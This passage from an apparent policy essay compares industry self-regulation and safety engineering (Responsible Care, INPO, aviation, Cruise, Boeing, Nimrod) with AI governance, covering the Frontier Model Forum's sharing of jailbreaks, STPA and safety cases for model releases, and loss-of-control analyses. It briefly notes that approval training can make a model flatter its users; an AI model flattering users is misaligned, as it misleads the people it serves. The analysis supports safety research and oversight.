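A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox divided each emission by the size of spill that requires an emergency report for that chemical. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 10 pounds of arsenic count as 10 and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol count as 2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this scored poorly, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

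Members had worse scores than other firms when the programme began. They also improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the gap was not significant in a stricter model that allows for permanent differences between firms. The stricter model is a weak test because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither approach found any benefit from membership. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

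King and Lenox blamed opportunism. Heavy polluters gain the most from appearing responsible, and membership makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish them from firms that are making an effort. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the same problems, as well as the problem of firms that benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

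The study measured routine emissions, not the risk of a disaster like Bhopal. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully, and the study's models explained very little of the variation in improvement.

The industry did change Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Responsible Care later moved to outside certification more generally. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. Their data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether outside checks reduced members' pollution. The study of ISO 9001 firms in California found no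 fall in total injury costs after certification, which is a reason not to assume that they did.

### Why one body had more power

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to one another's accidents | High; one accident could stop the industry's growth | High; the public blamed the whole industry |
| Performance visible to peers | Chief executives heard every plant's grade | Firms assessed themselves |
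| Penalties | Higher premiums, loss of accreditation, pressure on company boards | Expulsion, which the association had not used |
| Regulator behind the body | The NRC could close a plant and heard from INPO about serious problems | No regulator enforced the codes |

Firms in both industries organised because they were exposed to one another's accidents, but this doesn't explain why their results differed. Jennifer Nash has noted that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered unsafe. Such an industry can restore its reputation by becoming safer or merely by looking safer, and telling which requires seeing each firm's performance.

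Penalties then give laggards a reason to improve. INPO's strongest penalties came from two other organisations that relied on its expertise, the insurer and the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The chemical association had no outside organisation to penalise members who broke its codes, so it would have had to punish its own dues-paying members itself.

Two cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. INPO also had fewer members, similar technology at many plants and, in its early years, little competition between them. It stayed out of lobbying, whereas in offshore oil the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the National Commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

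### Aviation and the robotaxi firms

Airlines share information about incidents but do not grade one another. Since 1976, US pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA. Reporting depends on trust, and NASA does not regulate the people who report. When a hazard is serious, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue a directive that describes the unsafe condition and requires every affected operator to show that it has dealt with the problem.

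Aviation companies also learn from accidents in other countries. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots held the aircraft in a stall until it crashed. Airbus replaced the sensors on every jet of two types, other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions, and airlines around the world had to train pilots for stalls at high altitude.

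*A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Aleksandar Bauranov's summer 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes similar arrangements for self-driving cars. In October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car failed to detect her underneath, tried to pull over and dragged her six metres. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and also kept moving, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles.

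Bauranov wants NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to define common categories of incident and to collect reports of near misses, such as emergency braking and remote takeovers by humans. Under the proposal, Congress would let the agency issue directives like the FAA's. If one company's car kept moving after a collision, every other company would have to test for the same fault, correct it and prove the fix by a deadline. Independent investigators would publish analyses of the most important cases.

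The proposal suits an industry with few firms and cars that record almost everything. Companies would not have to reveal their software, because a directive would specify what the car must not do. But if sharing were only voluntary, Waymo would probably contribute most of the lessons and receive few in return, because it provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides. NHTSA would therefore need authority over all the firms and enough staff to use it, but it lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

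### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit body for frontier AI developers. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers three kinds of information:

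- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive under its information-sharing agreement only for safety and security, for instance to improve tests or safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop resources for reducing cyber and biological risks. The Forum says the exchanges led to concrete improvements, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to assess them.

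This resembles INPO's circulation of lessons, but not its inspections. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no grades, peer inspections or penalties. Members learn about jailbreaks that competitors have found, but not whether those competitors' hazard analyses are sound. The Forum also has no known link to insurance or accredited training. Important developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies, are not members, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier firms.

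AI developers can probably be harmed by one another's accidents, since a disaster involving one model could bring strict rules for all. But they also compete hard, and a smaller failure at one company could send customers to its rivals. They cooperate most easily when their commercial interests coincide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors that extracted their models' outputs, which can help train a rival model.

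Firms that compete can still have stronger peer review. INPO continued after some nuclear operators began to compete, and its members are not allowed to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. But reactor designs are relatively standard, whereas an AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. An engineer visiting from a competitor could learn a great deal about them in two weeks.

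Antitrust law is a further obstacle. If rival developers agreed to delay a model or punish a company for releasing one early, they could be accused of restricting competition. In February 2026, the US antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance for business collaboration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, urged them to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. These would make sharing easier, but the Forum would still need members willing to submit to inspection.

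The Forum could avoid punishing members itself by passing serious findings to a regulator, as INPO does. However, the Forum warned in its 2026 brief that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. INPO partly resolves this conflict by first telling an operator's managers about anything the law requires the operator to report, so that they can report it themselves. If they do not report a violation of federal rules, INPO makes sure that the NRC learns of it.

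## Adapting hazard analysis and safety cases to machine learning

Anyone who inspects an AI developer for a regulator or industry body needs a way to judge whether the developer has found its hazards. The established methods come from industries whose engineers specify what each part of a product should do. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from training data, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Researchers have nevertheless tried two of these methods, FMEA and STPA, on AI systems, and AI companies have borrowed the safety case.

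### FMEA: scoring one failure at a time

Engineers begin an FMEA by listing what each part of a product, or each step of a process, has to do. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps. For each function, the team writes down how it could fail and what the effect would be, and rates the severity of that effect from 1 to 10. It then finds the cause and rates how often the failure is likely to occur. Finally, it lists the checks that might catch the failure and rates the chance of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first. Because a higher number means a higher priority, a high detection score has to mean that the checks would probably miss the failure.

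Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a language model to answer customers' questions about medicines. One function is to state the right dose, and one possible failure is to tell a parent to give a child the adult dose. The team might rate severity at 9, because the child could be seriously ill. It might rate occurrence at 3, because the error was rare in tests, and detection at 7, because no employee reads the answers before customers do. The risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 7 = 189. If the team adds a program that compares every dose with the official leaflet, the detection score might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 54.

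The scores are only rough rankings, so their product can mislead. If the model often gives the wrong opening hours for a shop, the team might rate severity at 3, occurrence at 9 and detection at 7, which also gives 189. A team that worked strictly down the list would treat the wrong opening hours as being as urgent as the overdose.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA by adding causes outside the model, such as the data it searches, the tools it uses and the procedures of the people around it. It lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for each failure. This would help the pharmacy, where replacing the leaflets that the model searches could change its answers without any change to the model. But an FMEA still examines failures one at a time, so it can miss accidents that happen when every part works.

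### STPA: analysing the decision to release a model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a harm and looks for decisions or commands that could lead to it. At an AI company, one such decision might be a release board's approval of a new model for sale. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* describes a comparable process with three stages (anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, decide) and senior decision-makers involved throughout.

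The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case deaths in an attack that the model helped someone carry out. The hazard is that the public can use a model whose dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a rule for the whole system, that the company must not offer the public such a model.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and which information comes back. The board can tell the product team to release a model, hold it or withdraw it, and the product team controls the computers that run it. The test team reports to the board on the model's abilities and safeguards, and after release the board also receives incident reports. The board bases its decisions on its understanding of the model, which may be wrong.

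The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For the board's approval, they might find the following.

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The board holds back an update that repairs a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale |
| The board gives it in the wrong circumstances | Tests show abilities that the safeguards cannot handle, and the board approves the model anyway |
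| It comes too early | The board approves the model before the test results are complete |
| It stays in force too long | The approval still applies after the product team has retrained the model or connected it to new tools |

A safety review might easily overlook the missing approval, since people tend to assume that refusing a release is always safe.

In the last step, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might happen and turn the causes into requirements. For an approval that comes before the test results are complete, they might write this list.

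| Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The report covers finished tests only, so the board believes that testing is over | The report lists every planned test and marks those still running |
| The results are complete but belong to an earlier version of the model | The release software blocks any version other than the tested one |
| The company has announced a launch date and the testers run out of time | A late result moves the launch date |
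| The board approves on condition that the last tests go well, and nobody has the job of checking | The approval takes effect only when a named person confirms the results |

An FMEA of the parts would probably miss these cases, because the model, the tests and the safeguards could all work as intended in each one. Some of the requirements are also stronger than others. Software that blocks an untested version works even when the board is in a hurry, but a fuller report helps only if the board reads it.

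### What practitioners thought in 2022

Rismani, Shelby and their colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies to find out whether people in the industry would use such methods. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eleven participants were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as systems that treat some groups unfairly. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten.

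The practitioners welcomed the structure. Their own methods varied from project to project, and they had no agreed definition of the risks they were supposed to manage. Many had come across something like FMEA before. STPA was less familiar, but they liked that it started from the people who might be harmed and considered the model in its surroundings.

They were much less hopeful about getting their companies to use either method. Product teams were rewarded for launching products, and one ethics analyst said the job "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Some teams avoided ethics review where it was optional. Time was short, and one research manager described having a month to build a set of test data. Responsibilities were often unclear. One product manager could not say whether the research team or the product managers should check that test data represented the product's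 users.

Estimating probabilities was another obstacle. One researcher said nobody could tell whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA's occurrence score little better than a guess. STPA doesn't need this score, but it requires more cooperation between teams. A product manager called both methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person to use them.

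Rismani and colleagues also describe a smaller study with a gloomier conclusion. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Teams had little incentive to use the tools, the industry moved fast, and people underestimated how much work a robust system takes.

These interviews are good evidence about the obstacles, because the practitioners knew their own companies. They are weak evidence about the methods, because none of the 30 was a safety engineer and a few minutes' explanation is not enough to learn what either method can find.

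A newer study suggests that the understanding of safety remains narrow further down the supply chain. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that developers who build products on AI models consistently took "AI safety" to mean concrete faults in their own software, such as invented facts, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. Developers who think this way will fix many real problems, but a hazard that arises between the company that trained the model and the company that built a product on it may be no one's responsibility.

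### Trials on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: one that warns of blood infections in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that turns text into images for artists planning videos. The earlier steps of STPA needed more adaptation than the search for unsafe commands and their causes, which needed little change.

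Adapting hazard analysis to machine learning meant widening the definition of a loss to include, for instance, patients' privacy and artists' creativity. It also meant allowing for parts that change roles. A warning system normally advises the doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the software in effect controls the doctor, and the diagram used in the analysis has to show that. An audit of the software alone could find the warnings acceptably accurate, and a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood one.

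The image generator was the hardest system to fit into a hazard analysis, because people can use it for almost anything. The boundary "use of the demo" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control, so the analysts narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard. In that process, the artist chooses the words, a filter screens the images and someone decides whether to publish. Narrowing the boundary makes a general-purpose system manageable, but the analysis covers only that use.

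They also found a type of cause that traditional STPA rarely covers, in which retraining, an update or a new use takes a system beyond what its safeguards were built for. Launch deadlines came up again as a problem. An analyst at an image company might not have time to review the training data before the product shipped, which could leave the product with a badly designed filter.

The trials took a lot of work. For the insulin system alone, the lead analyst met with its researchers every month for eight months. The study shows that STPA is workable for AI, but not that it finds more than a good conventional review would, because nobody analysed the same three systems by another method.

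In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used STPA to analyse how a hypothetical AI company could lose confidential code through a language model that helps its researchers. At the time, frontier AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify organisational, human and operational causes that such unstructured discussions may miss.

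The word "may" is needed because Mylius did not also hold a workshop on the same scenario and compare the results. An AI company could run that comparison cheaply by giving one team a workshop and another STPA, and having independent engineers judge which hazards on each list were real. STPA itself need not be expensive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two part-time engineers spent five months finding defects, and catching those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

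*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) offers prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. It covers only a simple arrangement with one controller. It leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training, which are probably where analysts most need help.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer constructed from laws and companies' published documents. Some of their clearest findings concern authority. The documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it. They name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can cut it back. The equivalent in the release example would be a board that can approve a model but has no clear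 way to withdraw it. The documents also don't name who assesses catastrophic risks or reports incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such people may exist inside the companies, and other analysts might have drawn the diagram differently. But unlike most general criticism of AI governance, the findings are specific enough for a company to refute by naming such a person. STPA itself needed little adaptation. The team did not rank the hazards, because it had no data to estimate their likelihood or severity.

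### How the safety case reached AI companies

A hazard analysis is mainly for a company's own engineers, while a safety case also has to persuade other people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Other industries followed, including offshore oil, the military, health care and, more recently, high-rise building. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it.

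In 2024 two groups of researchers, led by Clymer and by Buhl, proposed safety cases for frontier AI. Both cited the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them that year and developed sample arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that much of the original practice was lost when safety cases were adapted to AI. In nuclear power or aerospace, engineers start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the product retires. AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, and mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. An aircraft maker tests how a propeller withstands a bird strike,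 but its safety case also rests on design decisions that engineers made years earlier. For a language model, such decisions would include the choice of training data and the decision to use a new type of model.

The hazard analysis in AI safety cases is also limited. It tends to begin with a few catastrophic capabilities, and Clymer's group defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. Engineers in other industries would record the hazard first and rate its severity afterwards. If they left out hazards below a high threshold, they could miss a small problem that grows as more people use the product.

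Some AI safety cases lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A test result shows that the model failed certain tasks under certain conditions. Someone still has to explain why those tasks are hard enough, why a determined attacker could not get more out of the model, and why the result will hold after the next update. Without that explanation, reviewers have no reasoning to challenge and can do little except accept or reject the test score.

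The York group sketches how a fuller safety case might treat a model's knowledge of weapons. The developer would trace the hazard to the training data, record that it cannot remove all the dangerous material, and add training so that the model refuses harmful requests. It would then state how much risk remained and name a person who accepts that risk and any side effects of the added training. For example, training on human approval can make a model flatter its users.

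This critique is persuasive about what is missing, and most of the missing steps would cost far less than training a model. But it deals with published research, and a company's internal records may be fuller. Clymer's group also chose to cover only release decisions, and said that others could adapt its approach to training. The York group's alternative is a sketch that no developer has used on a real model.

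### Whether safety engineering transfers to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue for traditional safety methods by defining an AI system broadly, as the model together with its data, users, managers and incentives. By that definition, AI is "not so novel". One of their examples is an American program that chose which patients should receive extra care, using the past cost of each patient's treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The error came from the choice of measure rather than from anything peculiar to machine learning, and it occurred even though the developers had been concerned about bias.

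Boeing cited the good record of a flight control system on a military tanker to regulators as evidence that a related system was safe on the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company that tests a model in one setting and sells it for another takes the same kind of risk.

The opposing view is that general-purpose models lack the fixed use, specified behaviour and record of failures that safety engineers rely on. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) accepts that much technical work on AI safety is safety engineering, but argues that treating the whole field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some projects. This argument is compatible with using safety engineering methods wherever they fit.

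*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review hosted by Oxford University, allows a rough test of both positions. It compares AI practice with established standards and sorts the problems found into three types. It lists 30 problems for the stages from planning to deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
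| AI conflicts with established risk management or challenges it | 14 | Setting limits on risk that relate to actual harm |
| Companies do not apply methods that experts already accept | 10 | Considering foreseeable misuse |
| Scientists do not yet agree | 6 | Designing tests that stay valid as models improve |

The ten problems of application support Kroll and colleagues' view, since companies could work on them without waiting for new science. The 14 conflicts only partly support the opposing view, because some exist where the old methods are hard to apply to the technology and others where AI companies chose a different practice. The classification is a matter of judgement, so the counts are only a guide.

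The sceptics have a strong case about the lack of a fixed use. Under the standards, engineers begin with the intended use and then consider foreseeable misuse. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) states that it is difficult to anticipate all the ways the public might use its models. Customers can also retrain a model for a new purpose, which blurs the line between user and manufacturer. The storyboard trial shows that engineers can still analyse one use thoroughly. But they cannot list every use and declare the list complete, as a safety case for a whole general-purpose model would seem to require.

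Failure statistics are also scarce, but the shortage affects some methods much more than others. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers combine the measured failure rates of individual parts. A language model has no comparable parts, and developers instead tie their safeguards to capability levels. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, these levels measure what a model can do, not how likely or severe the harm would be.

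Databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap in evidence because they depend on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted publicity. Many safeguards are also too new to have a track record. The evidence is better for cyberattacks, where there is plenty of experience from before AI, and researchers have built nine numerical risk models for them.

Kroll and colleagues would add that older industries often had less reliable numbers than they believed. Organisations multiplied together low probabilities that manufacturers had merely asserted, and then ignored the risk. Several traditional precautions do not need probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects such strategies, including making a system stronger than necessary, dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread, and designing it to fail safely. The pharmacy's software could fail safely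 by referring a customer to a pharmacist whenever the dose check did not work.

Without probabilities, though, a company can't easily show that it has done enough. Even under Britain's flexible rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, someone has to estimate whether the next safeguard would cost far more than it is worth. For a catastrophe that could kill a large part of humanity, multiplying even a tiny probability by the severity gives an enormous expected loss. That figure would seem to justify almost any expense on either of two safeguards, so it hardly helps a manager choose between them.

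Learned behaviour is hardest to analyse with methods that begin with a specification. One researcher in the 2022 interviews doubted that anyone could list a large model's functions for an FMEA, because the functions have no clear boundaries inside the model. Tests are an imperfect substitute, since small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result and a weak test may miss some of what a model can do. STPA copes better because it does not require a specification of every component, and its diagrams have always included people, whose behaviour is not specified either. But one update can change a model's behaviour for every user at once, while people rarely all change their behaviour together. An analysis of a model therefore goes out of date sooner than an analysis of a control room, and the company has to repeat it whenever the model changes.

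Developers may still be able to remove a hazard at its source when a system's behaviour is learned, and safety standards prefer this to any added safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that developers can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Filtering works less well against simple tendencies such as abusive language, so it looks more promising for knowledge of weapons, where the possible harm is greater.

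The review raises more serious doubts about safety cases than the York group does. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems, and the method is less useful when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Better arguments cannot make up for hazards that nobody found, and a polished case may give managers false confidence. These limits are a good reason not to accept a single document as proof that a general-purpose model is safe. They are a much weaker objection to a safety case for one use, such as the pharmacy's, where engineers can list the users, the information available to the model and the worst likely mistakes.

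Developers also have some choice about how general their products are. An AI company could limit a new model's uses, as the engineers of the roadworks truck limited its steering. It could first release the model for a few purposes it had analysed, then add others as it analysed them. This would reduce sales, because customers pay for a general-purpose model partly to find uses its developer never considered.

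## Why adoption stays superficial

An honest hazard analysis may show that a company should sell less, launch later or redesign a product, so managers have a motive for decoupling. But in several of the cases below, people seem to have believed they were doing safety work.

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees in a lower fuselage bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

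The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team and completed it before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, three years after the fire. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

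*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a judge's talk to a nuclear industry conference, describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. The officials responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although about 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, still had no proper mitigation.

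The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An engineer who believes the aircraft is already safe sees an unresolved hazard as a gap in the paperwork, and closes it by finding suitable words. Crews reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but the leaks came to seem normal because no disaster followed.

The form of a safety case can encourage superficial adoption, since the people writing it start from the claim that the system is safe and then collect support for it. Haddon-Cave warned that Goal Structuring Notation diagrams, some of which he had seen stretch for yards, could become self-fulfilling. Consultants also had a commercial reason to write long reports, which helped justify their invoices.

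Auditors did not correct the problem, because they tended to check how a safety case was produced and not its substance. Lord Cullen, who had also led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had heard the same complaint when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Hindsight makes any missed hazard look obvious, and a reviewer who knows where the fire started will look there first. The risks the document left open are better evidence, because anyone who read it in 2005 could have counted them.

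Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short and give maintainers and operators a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would argue that specific risks were under control. It is easier to adopt a new name superficially than to fake the involvement of maintainers, who were the ones who knew about the leaks.

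### A response plan that nobody followed

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a written crash response plan, but its staff abandoned it on the night of a serious crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by technical investigators.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off together from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Cruise car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone in time. She left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software was tracking both her and the Nissan, whose paths could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision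 between them.

The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, which immediate braking would have prevented. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at 30 km/h and ran her over.

The car then stopped for about a twentieth of a second. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car began to pull over to the kerb, as its designers intended after a minor crash. It dragged the woman six metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Without that, it might have gone on for 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

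| Time after the crash | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 5 seconds | Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving |
| 2 minutes | A bystander called the emergency services |
| 20 minutes | Cruise's incident team rated the crash "Sev-1", a minor collision |
| 2 hours | Cruise raised the rating to "Sev-0", a major crash with injury, and opened a crisis "war room" |
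| 6 hours | A message in the war room stated that the car had moved with the woman underneath |
| 1 day | Cruise's first report to NHTSA omitted the dragging |
| 9 days | Its second report omitted the dragging too |
| 22 days | California suspended Cruise's permits |
| 31 days | Its third report mentioned the dragging, and Cruise recalled 950 cars |

Cruise staff did not follow the response plan because they found it "too manually intensive". The people in the war room were supposed to establish the cause of the crash and decide what to do next, but they soon concentrated almost entirely on the media. Managers thought journalists were unfairly blaming the company for what the Nissan's driver had done.

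The incident team rated the collision "minor" based on the contractors' description, even though the contractors had seen and heard it. The reports do not explain why. Koopman found no sign of a scripted handover between the contractors and the company, and no mention of practice drills. People who first use a plan in an emergency are likely to find it too laborious, because they have to learn it while carrying it out.

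By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. Cruise showed city officials the full video. But California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise did not tell it about the dragging at their first meeting, and Cruise partly blamed a poor internet connection. NHTSA's officials did not see the full video in their meeting either. The law firm attributed the first written report to a paralegal with little supervision, although a senior lawyer and the communications director had approved a draft that left out the dragging.

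An unused plan explains the confusion of the first night better than it explains the reports, because by the following morning Cruise had the information and chose not to volunteer it. Koopman describes this as a common industry attitude, in which companies answer regulators' questions but offer nothing more. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company was trying to win back its permits.

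Cruise's chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators also left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month. Koopman argues that the handling of the crash, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its operations in 2023.

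### A safety system that staff could not explain

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing created nearly every safety structure an outsider might ask for. Its board set up a permanent safety committee. The company opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, required safety training and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. In 2020 the FAA accepted the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft division.

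Congress then ordered an independent review. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and held over 250 interviews at six sites. Their February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that Boeing's procedures matched the international framework, but that many employees did not know what the safety management system was for or what part they played in it.

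Boeing's safety documents were complex and kept changing. When the company revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". It counted how many people had completed safety training but didn't measure whether they had become more competent. Product safety determined about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

Employees also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety concerns. Managers did not consistently enter these reports into the system, so a hazard that several teams had noticed could look like an isolated complaint or not appear at all. Some employees hesitated to file a report because the manager who set their pay might also have to investigate it.

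Employees also doubted that the system would last, so they had little reason to learn it. Their doubts had some basis. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that it expected a formal safety management system to bring only small benefits. In 2015 it promised to implement one as part of a legal settlement. When it expanded the system after the crashes, it kept its older safety reviews running alongside and assured staff that the new system would not disrupt them.

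Seven weeks before the experts reported, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Workers had opened the panel in the factory to repair rivets without making the required record, so nobody inspected it when it was closed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident and had not identified such risks in advance.

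More recent evidence is better. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates that declare new aircraft safe to fly. The comparison was fair because both inspected aircraft built in the same period. Over eight months they found similar production quality, and the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates for its 737 MAX and 787 from July 2026 (FAA, 2026). But the comparison tested production quality and Boeing's inspectors, and could not show whether mechanics now trust Speak Up, the company's system for reporting safety concerns. The FAA said it would keep watching Boeing's safety culture.

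*FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 60 American 787s because Boeing had no records of required checks on fuel tank sealant. Faulty sealant could let lightning ignite the fuel. The FAA confirmed that Boeing now does these checks during production, so the order probably reflects older failings. Still, missing records had also hidden the work on the exit panel. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit that same month of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers.

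### Counting injuries at Texas City

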